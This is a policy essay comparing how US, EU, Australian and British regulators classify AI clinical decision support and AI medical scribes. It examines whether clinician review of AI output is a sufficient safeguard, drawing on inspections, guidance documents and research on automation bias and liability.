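If the man shows signs of sepsis, the choice is urgent and the tool fails the fourth criterion. Otherwise the citations help, though they may not be enough. Going by the depression example, the doctor should be able to open the full guideline and see how it applies to her patient. The output should also show what the model could not use. A warning that it did not read scanned documents would give her a reason to look for an allergy there. Without that warning, a doctor who checks every citation may still prescribe amoxicillin, because both chart entries are accurate and the guideline does recommend it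 for pneumonia.

A version of this tool could therefore reach American hospitals without the FDA reviewing it first. Its maker would need to limit the inputs, exclude emergency use, show the sources and suggest a single drug only where no other is suitable. The maker judges for itself whether it has met these conditions, at least until the FDA looks into it.

### What the basis is

In older decision support, the basis is easy to identify. One of the FDA's passing examples matches a kidney patient's details to the criteria in practice guidelines and lists the treatments that fit. The software displays the same rule it used to produce the list, so a doctor who checks the rule has checked the basis for the list.

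A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its recommendation. The explanation may be medically sound and still omit whatever led the model to recommend amoxicillin, which could be no more than how often the drug is mentioned alongside pneumonia in its training text. That possibility is enough to make the legal phrase ambiguous. The later section on interface design covers experiments on explanations.

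On one reading, the basis is the evidence that supports the recommendation. The doctor checks that the guideline exists, that it recommends the drug and that her patient fits the description. She doesn't need to know how the model arrived at its answer, just as she doesn't need to know how a colleague thought of a drug if he can show her good grounds for it. This check works well for citations, where it catches an invented source or a misread guideline. It doesn't catch the missed allergy, because nothing in the evidence shown points to it.

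On the other reading, the basis is whatever actually produced the recommendation. Parts of the FDA's text favor this reading. The agency faults the mammogram software because the doctor cannot understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations", and it says a clear view of "how the logic was applied for the patient" will help her. The maker of a tool built on a large language model probably could not supply that reliably. Yet the FDA now asks only for a summary of the general approach and lists AI techniques among the possible approaches, so a sentence about a model that retrieves guidelines might be enough to meet that request.

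The FDA has not chosen between the two readings. The statute's stated purpose is that the clinician should not rely primarily on the recommendation. The first reading can serve that purpose if the evidence would have led her to the same decision without the software. To know that, she has to work through the guideline and the chart herself. The more independent her review, the less time the software saves her, which was the cardiologist's problem with the chart summary.

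### Objections from industry and from the wording

Companies and their allies objected that the FDA's 2022 guidance went beyond the law. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, wrote that it "set a dismal record for pushback". According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee argued that the agency had imposed conditions without a clear basis in the statute and so held back new products. The law firm had warned in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Final Guidance* (2022) that the text introduced new concepts and ambiguities and "may be challenging to implement in practice".

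The critics have a point about the wording, because Congress wrote nothing in section 520(o)(1)(E) about automation bias, urgent decisions, single answers or training data. The ban on urgent uses is the easiest to defend, because a doctor without time to review the basis cannot review it independently. That reasoning belongs under the fourth criterion, where the FDA has now put it. The rule against single answers has less support in the text, and the agency has given up much of it in practice.

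A doctor can immediately use some items on the disclosure list, such as the patient's details and a note of missing data, but while a patient waits she can do little with others, such as the distribution of training cases across ten hospitals. A hospital committee choosing software could use that information, but the fourth criterion is about the clinician who makes the decision. The FDA partly concedes this point by advising against information overload. It also lets makers use other methods if the clinician can still review the basis, which partly answers the complaint that its demands are unworkable.

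Another objection rests on the statute's wording. The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends and what the software enables, so a product can meet it even if users approve every antibiotic within two seconds, provided that the basis was there for them to read. The same emphasis appears in another part of the section, which lets the health secretary bring excluded software back under device law after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In making that finding, the secretary must consider, among other things, whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis, but the listed factors do not include whether they take that opportunity.

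The argument for this test is that lawmakers need one a company can apply before it sells anything, and a company can show what its screen displays more easily than how tired doctors will use it. That is a fair reason for the test's form, but it means a product can pass without evidence of how often doctors catch its errors. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such testing could include planted errors, but the agency doesn't ask for them.

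### FDA action since January 2026

The FDA still lists the January guidance as final. Its main new step concerns software that is clearly a device. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) asking for comments on how to assess, test and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper sets no new requirements, although the director of the agency's digital health centre said the goal was "formal policy guidance".

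The paper sorts risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm would follow from relying on a wrong output. A function under continuous clinician supervision ranks differently from an autonomous one, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Supervision would thus be a matter of degree, whereas the 2016 statute classifies a function as either a device or not. The FDA is also considering testing modelled on how clinicians earn their credentials, with benchmarks first and then evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions.

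Some of the FDA's questions concern who can check the basis for an output. The agency asks about functions used by generalists rather than specialists, and whether patients are less able to judge an output's reliability, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The 2026 guidance doesn't distinguish generalists from specialists in its definition of a health professional, which includes physicians, pharmacists, dentists and technologists, but it expects explanations to suit the intended user. The agency is also weighing whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

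Some drafting tools do count as devices. In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to two of them, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The designation speeds up development and review but isn't clearance to sell. Both products analyse chest X-rays and draft preliminary findings or report text for a doctor to review. Because they read images, they fail the first criterion, and the radiologist's review cannot exempt them from device law.

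Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes but asked the agency not to count software functions outside the statutory definition as devices. That would leave the section 520(o) exclusions unchanged, but it would not protect the single-antibiotic tool, which is still legally a device and depends on the FDA's continued restraint.

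## The case for classifying by what the output is used for

The European Union classifies medical software by what its output is used for. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, with no exception for output that a clinician has checked first. Supporters of this approach can hold their view without believing that clinicians check badly, because they can leave it to an outside assessor to examine the quality of checking once the product is in a class that requires one.

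The best argument for classifying by use comes from the hypothetical case. The family doctor reviews and signs her note on the evening of the visit, and others then rely on it. The cardiologist reads it a week later, and a hospital doctor may read it next year while choosing a drug in an emergency. Neither was at the visit, so if the note lists amiodarone instead of amlodipine and the family doctor missed the error, they have little chance of noticing it. Her signature may also make them less inclined to check.

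The approach also fits the idea that a device's class should reflect its "inherent risks", in the Council's phrase, which seems to mean the risks that exist before anyone applies a control. On this view, clinician review should not affect a device's class, even when it is a good control.

### Rule 11 and its three parts

Annex VIII to the MDR contains the rules for assigning classes, and Rule 11 covers software. The Medical Device Coordination Group, where the EU's national authorities sit, approved MDCG 2019-11, its guidance on applying Rule 11, and approved a revised version in 2025. The revision divides Rule 11 into three sub-rules.

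| Sub-rule | Software it covers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 11a | Software intended to provide information that people use to take diagnostic or therapeutic decisions | IIa; IIb if the decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention; III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration |
| 11b | Software intended to monitor physiological processes | IIa; IIb for vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger |
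| 11c | All other software | I |

Sub-rule 11b matters little for generated text, so the dispute over scribes is whether they fall under 11a or 11c. The guidance mostly rules out reading 11a as a rule only for diagnostic programs, a reading that would leave scribes in Class I. As quoted in *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026), an article by the Swedish scribe company Tandem Health, the guidance treats providing information for medical decisions as characteristic of all medical device software. Sub-rule 11a is therefore "generally applicable" to such software, apart from software with no medical purpose.

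This leaves very little in Class I. A manufacturer that accepts that its scribe is a medical device has conceded most of the case for Class IIa, which requires certification by a notified body. A better defence is to argue that the scribe has no medical purpose and is therefore not a medical device.

Sub-rule 11a covers information that someone uses to make a decision, so it assumes that a person decides. Vendors usually point out that the doctor makes the decision, but this does not help them under 11a, because a doctor who reads the output and then chooses the treatment is using it as the sub-rule describes.

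How high the class should be is less clear. The regulation covers decisions that "may cause" death, and a wrong entry about a blood thinner could lead to a death. A strict reading might therefore put an ordinary scribe in Class III. Tandem's summary uses a less strict test, whether a wrong output is reasonably likely to cause such harm, and the Swedish authorities went no higher than Class IIa.

### Sweden's inspection of Tandem Health

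Slides that appear to come from Sweden's Medical Products Agency (Läkemedelsverket) describe written checks on 65 software makers with Class I products under the older EU directive. Common faults included mistakes about whether a product was a device and which class it belonged to. In early 2026 the agency then turned to AI scribes in Swedish health care, and the firms it inspected included Tandem, which had placed its scribe in Class I.

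The inspectors compared the scribe's stated purpose with its actual use. They read the marketing claims, the instructions and parts of the technical file, and examined how the software worked. Tandem gave them a live demonstration, and they then tested the product with simulated consultations.

They recorded one nonconformity, the product's classification. In Tandem's translation, the agency concluded that the product belonged in "at minimum Class IIa" and that Class I was "not compatible with EU MDR". It rated the nonconformity as minor because the scribe already carried a CE mark, the manufacturer's sign of conformity with EU law, and because Tandem had reviewed the classification itself and was preparing for Class IIa. Four lesser observations concerned the documents on intended purpose, how user materials distinguished the product, the use of the CE mark and the wording of the declaration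 of conformity.

Tandem Health gives four reasons for the finding. One is that the product supplies transcripts, summaries and draft notes that clinicians use as care continues, even if nobody makes a clinical decision during the visit itself. This reason alone is too broad, because it would also apply to word processors, which nobody proposes to certify even though clinicians rely on notes typed in them.

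Classifying software by what its output is used for can include the scribe without including word processors, because the agency found that the scribe infers and structures clinical information and does not merely transcribe it. A generative scribe selects and arranges information in every note, so it can put a symptom under the wrong heading or leave out a fall, which a word processor can't do.

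Another reason was that Tandem's own risk management file listed delayed diagnosis caused by misinterpreted information as a risk. If a faulty note can delay a diagnosis, then notes influence diagnosis, which is what 11a concerns.

Other manufacturers will find this hard to avoid. ISO 14971 requires them to identify hazards, and a scribe's risk management file would be a poor one if it never mentioned a late or missed diagnosis. To argue that clinician review makes the residual risk acceptable, a manufacturer has to name the harm that review prevents, and that entry is then evidence against Class I. A firm that left the hazard out would risk an inspector recording a more serious fault.

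The remaining reason comes closest to the argument from review. It made no difference to the agency whether the clinician makes her decisions before or after the note is final, because the agency was looking at the care that follows. A scribe maker could argue that the draft cannot have influenced a doctor who had already chosen a treatment when she approved it. That may be true, but it doesn't address later care.

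Tandem's scribe received its Class IIa certificate on 21 May 2026 after a notified body assessed it, and the agency recorded that the company had remedied the fault. The agency considered Class IIa sufficient because the consequences of a wrong output, though meaningful, did not reach the threshold for a higher class.

Tandem wrote this account from a preliminary report, and its compliance and legal team reviewed the regulatory wording. The company says that it had the agency's permission to publish, that it made a classification error itself and that it has a commercial interest in the market. A firm that already holds a Class IIa certificate gains if its rivals need one too. The definitive report was due later in 2026 and does not yet seem to be public. The direct quotations from the agency are probably reliable, but Tandem paraphrased the four reasons and may have made them tidier than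 they were in the original.

An inspection of one company also does not settle the law for the EU. Tandem argues that the reasoning holds in every member state because the regulation is the same, but other national authorities can interpret it differently. Tandem had also marketed its product as a device, so the case is a weaker guide for makers that claim a purely administrative purpose. In a Legal 500 article published in November 2026, Finnish lawyers still described the question as debated. They considered the Swedish work particularly relevant and expected the answer to depend on how clinics use a scribe's output in practice.

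### Australia's test: what the software adds

The TGA also pays attention to what scribes do, but it draws the line in a different place. Under TGA guidance a scribe may transcribe, summarise and draft letters without being a device, so long as it adds no clinical content that the health professional did not state. The agency's table of borderline functions includes these:

| Function | Not a device | Device |
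|---|---|---|
| Referral letter | Passes on what the practitioner has already said or documented | Adds diagnostic or treatment suggestions |
| Summary of the patient's record | Organises information without assessing its clinical significance | Selects, prioritises or interprets information to generate such suggestions |
| Clinical coding | Assigns codes to what the visit already documented | Produces diagnostic conclusions from the codes |
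| Reference material | Retrieves it without applying it to a patient | Applies it to one patient's circumstances to generate suggestions |

Suppose a family doctor says aloud that a patient's dizziness is probably a side effect of blood pressure tablets. An AI scribe that writes this down is administrative software. If she doesn't say it and the scribe is designed to suggest it, the scribe is a medical device, even though the two notes could contain the same sentence and she would review both.

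Chart summaries fit the table badly. The cardiologist's one-page summary suggests no treatment, so it stays out of the right-hand column, but software can hardly reduce twelve years of records to a page without judging what matters. The TGA's example of an administrative discharge letter applies only if the product "does not determine what is relevant" from the patient's record. The cardiologist's tool would probably fail that condition, but it would not clearly meet the definition of a device.

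Clinician review does not determine whether a product is a device in any of the Australian examples. A clinician checks the output in all five examples of products that are not devices, but also in the example of a scribe that is a device only because its maker advertises it as guiding diagnosis and treatment. The TGA considers both the maker's claims and how a reasonable user would use the product given its design and presentation, so actual use counts a little more than it would if the TGA relied on the maker's wording alone.

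In July 2025 the TGA concluded that many scribes offered diagnoses and treatment options, and it then examined the market more closely. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, 2026), a presentation by a TGA official, describes the stages: researching suppliers and their products, educating the industry, and sending suppliers a voluntary request for information.

The results came out in October 2026. According to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026), the TGA identified about 100 suppliers, sent them a survey and received 40 replies. It then examined the 12 most widely used scribes:

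- eight had functions likely to make them medical devices;
- two needed more information before the TGA could tell;
- two were unlikely to be devices.

Those 12 products were not a random sample, and popular products may well have more features than the rest, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the whole market. But so many clinicians use them that the finding covers a large share of Australian consultations. The press named several companies whose products the TGA examined, including Heidi and Microsoft, but this doesn't show which group each product fell into. The agency does not comment on individual products, a government spokesperson said in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety*.

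Information Age also reported the TGA's finding that when scribes recommend diagnoses or treatments, it may not be clear how the software selected, prioritised or generated the information, which makes it hard for users to judge how reliable the output is. Many of these products began as transcription tools, and some suppliers may not have considered that they were now selling devices.

### Exempt decision support in Australia

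A scribe that counts as a device can still avoid entry on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, which device makers otherwise need before they supply a product. The TGA exempts some clinical decision support if:

1. its only purpose is to give a health professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
2. it does not replace clinical judgement;
3. it does not analyse information that came from another medical device;
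4. it displays details of how it generated the recommendation.

Australia's criteria clearly resemble the FDA's, but software that meets Australia's criteria is still a device, while software that meets the FDA's is not a device in the United States. In Australia, the maker must still notify the TGA, comply with the Essential Principles for safety and performance, and be able to demonstrate that compliance.

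The condition about other devices could exclude many scribes with advanced features. A product that listens to a conversation and suggests causes of dizziness might qualify for the exemption. If it also analysed readings from the patient's home blood pressure monitor, it probably wouldn't. The TGA has reason to check how makers apply these conditions, because makers decide for themselves whether to notify a product as exempt. Harradine listed a systematic review of software notified as exempt among the agency's coming tasks.

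Suppliers that cannot use the exemption can stop selling the scribe, remove the functions that make it a device, or apply for registration. The same choices apply when an update adds such a function to a scribe already in use. Removing the functions is an easy option, but it exists only because Australia does not regulate plain summaries.

### Enforcement so far

In August 2026 Tracey Duffy, head of the TGA's product quality division, told a conference that the review had "moved into compliance action". Her concerns, reported in The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), included scope creep, software that influences clinicians' decisions, too little feedback from products in use and a lack of controls for foreseeable risks. She expected action within twelve months against suppliers that had put a device on the market without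 approval.

The TGA can send warning letters, issue infringement notices, seek injunctions or civil penalties and, as its most severe option, pursue criminal prosecution. In Harradine's slides, voluntary and assisted compliance come first, with escalation where necessary. No case against a scribe supplier seems to have become public since the October results. That may be because the agency prefers persuasion, or because little time has passed.

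Suppliers are meanwhile describing their products in terms that match the guidance. *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports that MedTalk AI, which a public health service chose in November, does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment, and that clinicians approve each note. The product also drafts care plans. The supplier's description is accurate if a plan contains only what the clinician said, but if the software adds a step the clinician left out, the TGA's table would classify that function as a device, however the supplier describes it.

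### What the British documents establish

A scribe that suggests diagnoses may well be a medical device, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a report on errors collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England. British press reports have nevertheless left the impression that the law covers no scribe at all. The same article, for example, reports that the MHRA "has not classified AI scribes as medical devices" and that 27 products are in use with no device classification.

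The MHRA has never ruled on scribes as a group, because it judges each product by its intended purpose. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter NHS England and the MHRA signed jointly on 29 July, places only "some" products outside device law, namely those meant solely for documentation tasks such as transcribing and summarising. Products that support diagnosis or treatment, or that take clinical actions automatically, are devices. The Next Web was therefore wrong to suggest that no scribe is regulated. It also described the exemption too narrowly, as covering systems that only transcribe, when plain summaries are exempt too.

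Part of the confusion comes from a change in official advice. NHS England's earlier guidance was as strict about summaries as the MHRA's, as Sinclair McAusland explained in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, and the NHS supplier registry required Class I status. The MHRA (2026) said in July that its new guidance "does not change the law", which is correct because the regulations date from 2002. But the advice on how to apply them did change, and version 3 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* reflects that change.

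The older advice had limited effect on how vendors presented themselves. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint based on a web search in November 2025, identified 118 scribes available to British clinicians, only nine of which explicitly claimed to be Class I devices. Others may have registered without advertising it, but the gap suggests that many suppliers had never accepted the stricter reading.

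The MHRA defends the exclusion by distinguishing a document's purpose from its usefulness. Software that reproduces a medical textbook on a screen is not a device, even though doctors use the book to diagnose. Nor is software that summarises a meeting of clinical experts, even if the summary is valuable for later decisions. This directly counters the Swedish reasoning, under which later use in care determines the classification.

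The textbook comparison is weak because a faithful copy leaves nothing out. The comparison with a meeting is fairer, but it assumes that condensing a clinical conversation is clerical work, which critics dispute. The Royal College of Physicians calls scribes "inference machines" that judge what is relevant and significant. Its *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that where summaries inform diagnosis or treatment, the software provides decision support "in all but name". The Swedish agency agrees on this point.

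A generative scribe may add a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. According to the MHRA, an unintended output like this does not in itself give the product a new intended purpose, though manufacturers should design their products to behave consistently with the stated one. A scribe meant to suggest diagnoses is therefore a device, but suggesting one by mistake does not make a scribe a device. The mistaken suggestion is more dangerous for the patient because nobody designed or tested it.

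British rules can be strict once a product counts as a device. A maker's claim that its product supports a clinician in diagnostic tasks can be enough to meet the "direct diagnosis" test and put the product in Class IIa.

For plain scribes, the British system relies on hospitals and clinicians instead of device law. Users must review, validate and approve any output before anyone relies on it for care, according to the July letter from NHS England. Boards must ensure that staff receive training, that somebody considers automation bias, and that contracts let them monitor performance and respond when the supplier updates its AI model. These duties are sensible, but they fall on many separate organisations, each of which would have to test the same product.

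*How to buy AVT* (2026), from Tortus, a company that sells scribes, makes the point more sharply, saying that NHS buyers now have to do an "assurance job" that a regulator and an outside auditor used to do. That somewhat overstates the loss. The registry asked only for Class I, which manufacturers generally declare themselves, so many scribes had never faced an outside assessor under device law. The certain loss is the manufacturer's legal duty to keep a risk file and show that the product meets the requirements.

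The position may change again. A national commission on AI in health care reported in September 2026, and the government has accepted all 44 of its recommendations, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The recommendations put less emphasis on approval before sale and more on evidence gathered while products are in use.

### Cost, borders and the reason to improve review

Opponents of the European approach point first to its cost. Outside certification costs more than a self-declaration, and the difference is hardest on a company with one product and a few employees. They also point to the limited capacity of notified bodies. The EU had designated 51 of them for medical devices, according to a document published by Sweden's parliament, Riksdagen, and their limited capacity was one reason the EU extended the transition period for older devices until the end of 2027 at the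 earliest. In its reply to a proposed revision of the device rules, which the EU is now considering, Läkemedelsverket warned that notified bodies might leave the market because the changes would affect their ability to keep expertise and stay profitable.

This objection is stronger in Europe than in Australia. An Australian supplier can switch off its suggestions and keep selling summaries. Under the Swedish reasoning, a European supplier would have to limit its product almost to verbatim transcripts, which few doctors want. A Class IIa certificate also triggers the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500 reports that the industry has long worried about over-regulation where the AI Act and medical device law overlap, and the recent amendments to the AI Act offered only later deadlines and some relief.

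A scribe company can obtain the certificate, as Tandem did, but Tandem had begun preparing before the inspection ended and may have had more money than most. Nobody has published figures for what certification costs scribe makers or how many would give up. Duffy responded to calls for a lighter approval process by saying that Australia does not yet have the post-sale monitoring needed to make one safe.

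The differences between countries are easier to document. In the table below a clinician reviews the output of every product.

| Product | EU, on the Swedish agency's reasoning | Australia | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the visit | Probably Class IIa | Not a device | Not a device |
| Same software, advertised as guiding diagnosis | At least Class IIa | Device | Device |
| Drafts a letter from the patient's record | Probably Class IIa | Not a device if the software does not choose what is relevant | Not a device if it adds nothing meant to affect decisions |
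| Suggests diagnoses nobody mentioned | At least Class IIa | Device, perhaps exempt from registration | Device, Class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis |

The rules differ even within the United Kingdom, where the MHRA guidance applies to Great Britain and EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. The same summarising scribe could therefore be an unregulated office tool in Liverpool and a Class IIa device in Belfast, if the authorities there followed the Swedish reading. The risk to the patient is the same in both cities. This variation is a fair complaint, but it applies equally to every country's rule and doesn't show which one is right.

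One objection to classifying by use is that a rule that ignores clinician review gives manufacturers no reason to improve that review. Rule 11 assigns the same class to a scribe that blocks the signature until the doctor has confirmed each drug and to one whose manual only asks her to read the note. The maker of the first scribe has spent money on safety without getting a lower class.

Defenders can answer that a well-designed check is rewarded later, when a Class IIa manufacturer has to satisfy a notified body that its risk controls work, because such a check is easier to defend than a sentence in a manual. A British maker of a plain summarising scribe doesn't have to provide this evidence under device law, so it has even less reason to invest. But this answer depends on notified bodies asking hard questions about review. Tandem has published a figure for errors in its drafts, but its article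 about the inspection doesn't give the share that clinicians caught.

Australia's exemption offers a direct incentive, since a supplier can avoid registration by showing clinicians how its software arrived at a recommendation. But the supplier can qualify without measuring whether clinicians find more errors as a result.

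## The case that clinicians cannot be the safeguard

The Australian exemption and the US exclusion both let a company rely on clinicians without measuring how many errors those clinicians catch. Several safety researchers and legal scholars expect that they catch few, and want regulators to stop treating the clinician as the final check. They also think the arrangement is unfair, because the clinician who signs takes the blame for a mistake the software made.

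### Watchfulness, training and time

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024), a commentary in JAMA, argues that a system is unreliable if its safety depends on people staying watchful, because people err. Better software may make them less watchful. According to AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, clinicians who use a model that rarely errs may miss the few errors it does make, an effect called vigilance decrement.

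Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer cuts the share of drafts with a serious error from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Reviewers now see errors so rarely that the share they catch falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. The fivefold reduction in flawed drafts then lowers the share of flawed notes after review only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025), a law professor at the University of Michigan, adds clinicians' limited training and time to the case. Price starts from flaws that developers overlook. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Federal review and hospitals' own tests may catch some of these flaws, but clinicians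 have to deal with the rest.

Price thinks clinicians are poorly prepared to catch the software's errors. Many doctors trained before anyone taught how algorithms fail, they tend to defer to software that is usually right, and they don't have time to double-check it. He adds that small and underfunded hospitals often lack the staff to test software, so they rely more on individual clinicians, and clinicians there tend to be the most rushed.

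Sometimes no expert is available to check the tool's work. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price imagined a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to double-check it. In that case, he said, "you just lost the value of the tool".

Not all of this applies to generated text. Price's examples mostly concern software that reads images or makes predictions, where a flaw may show up only across many patients, however carefully a doctor checks each one. A doctor needs no training in algorithms to see that a note records an examination she never performed, because she was in the room. For a plain scribe, then, the critics' case rests mainly on doctors' limited attention and time. For the cardiologist's chart summary, Price's objection about lost value applies almost unchanged, because checking the summary properly means reading the chart.

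*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) opens with an attentive endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If he accepts the flag, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful care. If he overrides it, he must document and justify his decision and reassure the patient, and he risks a claim for delayed diagnosis if the tool proves right. Disagreeing with the software takes more effort than agreeing, even when he is confident.

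The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably correct complex systems. The thyroid dilemma would trouble a doctor who gets an antibiotic recommendation. It hardly applies to a plain scribe, because a doctor is unlikely to be sued for deleting the record of an examination that never took place.

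Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint in The Lancet, that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, and that review reassures people more than it protects them. Experiments can test this by measuring how many errors reviewers catch.

### What the critics would do instead

Adler-Milstein and colleagues would keep the human check and use design to make vigilance more effective. In Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen make a related proposal, saying that oversight works only if clinicians know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. A family doctor with forty messages waiting has the authority to rewrite every draft but probably lacks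 the time.

In the short term, while clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants regulators and hospitals to tell them exactly what their job is. A doctor asked only to "review" a result may not know whether the hospital expects them to check its accuracy or explain it kindly to the patient. He also wants training, and monitoring of how the clinician and the software perform together.

In the long term, he wants regulators to assess some medical AI as an independent tool. Developers would test it with minimal help from clinicians, and experts would audit random samples of its work after it went on sale. Part of the appeal is that such tools could reach places with few specialists.

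For a scribe, this would mean counting the serious errors in unedited drafts. That is *g* in the comparison with unaided notes, and the developer could no longer rely on reviewers to reduce it. Few scribes would pass today, judging by the error rate in the pilot that Tandem Health cites. The audits would also have to be large, because if one note in a thousand contains a dangerous error, a random sample of 300 notes will include no such note about three times out of four.

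Auditors would be starting almost from scratch. Price (2026) writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that AI errors often go unnoticed and that hospitals have no obvious way to share the ones they find. He cites a study of problems reported to the FDA, in which most problems were technical but those involving human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients. That study covered regulated devices, and a plain scribe that falls outside device law would not normally appear in such reports.

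### Who answers for a signed draft

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* makes the same complaint from the industry's side, calling review "a crutch for manufacturers to defer risk" to users. It adds that manufacturers are often vague about the clinician's role. Some products don't make clear whether clinicians may rely on the output or must first form their own view, which can leave them liable for the software's mistakes. Hardian advises device makers and has an interest in bolder, more heavily regulated products, but it is criticizing companies like its own clients.

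Public officials can use review in the same way. Ontario's Auditor General found that the province's procurement agency had approved AI scribes that produced wrong, invented and incomplete notes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. Ministry spokespersons answered that doctors must review the notes, and that no patient harm had been reported among the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes. If AI errors often go unnoticed, as Price says, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

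Responsibility shifts to clinicians most clearly in contracts, such as those in which Heidi and Abridge leave accuracy to the clinician. Anima's *Release Notes* (2023) set similar terms for an early version of Annie, a British assistant that summarised patients' requests to their doctor. Anyone using it confirmed that they had read a list of its limitations, which included giving false information and suggesting drugs to which a patient was allergic. Users were to treat its output as "food for thought", and Anima was "not responsible nor liable" for decisions relating to the text.

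Under device law, the manufacturer of a regulated device still has to control its risks, regardless of its contract with a clinic. The maker of a plain scribe in Britain has no such duty, so the contract matters more there. Raj Ratwani, who studies human factors at MedStar Health, said in a KFF Health News article republished by HealthDay that "there is currently no safeguard in place" to vet scribe software at the federal level in the United States.

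Suppose the family doctor signs the note that lists amiodarone instead of amlodipine, and a hospital doctor later prescribes from it and harms the patient. A negligence claim would generally depend on whether each doctor took reasonable care. The family doctor could not simply blame the software, because she took responsibility for the note by signing it. She could argue that a reasonable doctor might also have missed one wrong word in a fluent page. A court might accept this, or it might hold that her profession expects more careful reading. If courts did accept it, evidence that reviewers miss many errors would protect doctors, and the patient might be able to claim only against the vendor.

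The patient never agreed to the vendor's terms, so a liability cap in those terms would probably not bind her. But she would normally have to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and the company would reply that it had told the doctor to check. If she won, an indemnity like Heidi's could let the company try to recover its loss from the doctor or clinic.

Courts have given little guidance so far. A journal article that Ethical Psychology reposted calls the signals from cases about software errors "somewhat faint". Newer lawsuits over documentation tools are not necessarily about accuracy. In November 2026 a mother filed a proposed class action against an Ohio children's hospital, alleging that it recorded visits and sent the conversations to a vendor without informed consent, according to National Law Review's *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI*. A ruling in that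 case would not settle who pays for a missed error.

When AI recommends a treatment, doctors face the least legal risk if they give standard care. A JAMA analysis by Price and colleagues, reported by HealthExec, found that doctors risk a malpractice suit if they follow AI advice to give a nonstandard treatment and the patient does badly. They run the same risk if they reject AI advice that matches established guidelines. Standard care is often good for patients, but this incentive gives doctors no special reason to check a conventional recommendation for errors.

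Organisations that defend doctors accept that the duty falls on their members. In September 2026 Medical Protection's *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* advised that doctors are responsible for ensuring that notes from transcription software reflect the consultation accurately and "do not omit potentially relevant information". It also told them to get training and to seek and document informed consent before using such tools, particularly those that share data with a third party. The advice responded to a University of Edinburgh review of the non-verbal cues that AI scribes miss. A doctor who has to add those cues may find nothing in the text to show that they are missing.

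Doctors seem to take their responsibility as reviewers seriously. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* and describe them as being and feeling legally responsible for outcomes, and as a buffer between patients and harmful AI outputs. This supports the defenders' view that accountability motivates careful reading. But Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports that Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors wrote that assistive AI risks placing "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

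### Two state laws that rely on review

California and Texas have both written clinician review into law. California's *AB 3030* (2024) requires clinics, health facilities and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The requirement doesn't apply if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message, according to the statute's text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws.

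An earlier version of the bill would have required a disclaimer even on reviewed messages, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The disclaimer could have mentioned the review. By August 2024, legislators had amended the bill to exempt reviewed messages (Medical Board of California, 2024). In August 2026, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which oversees therapists among others, still listed the disclosure duty as existing law.

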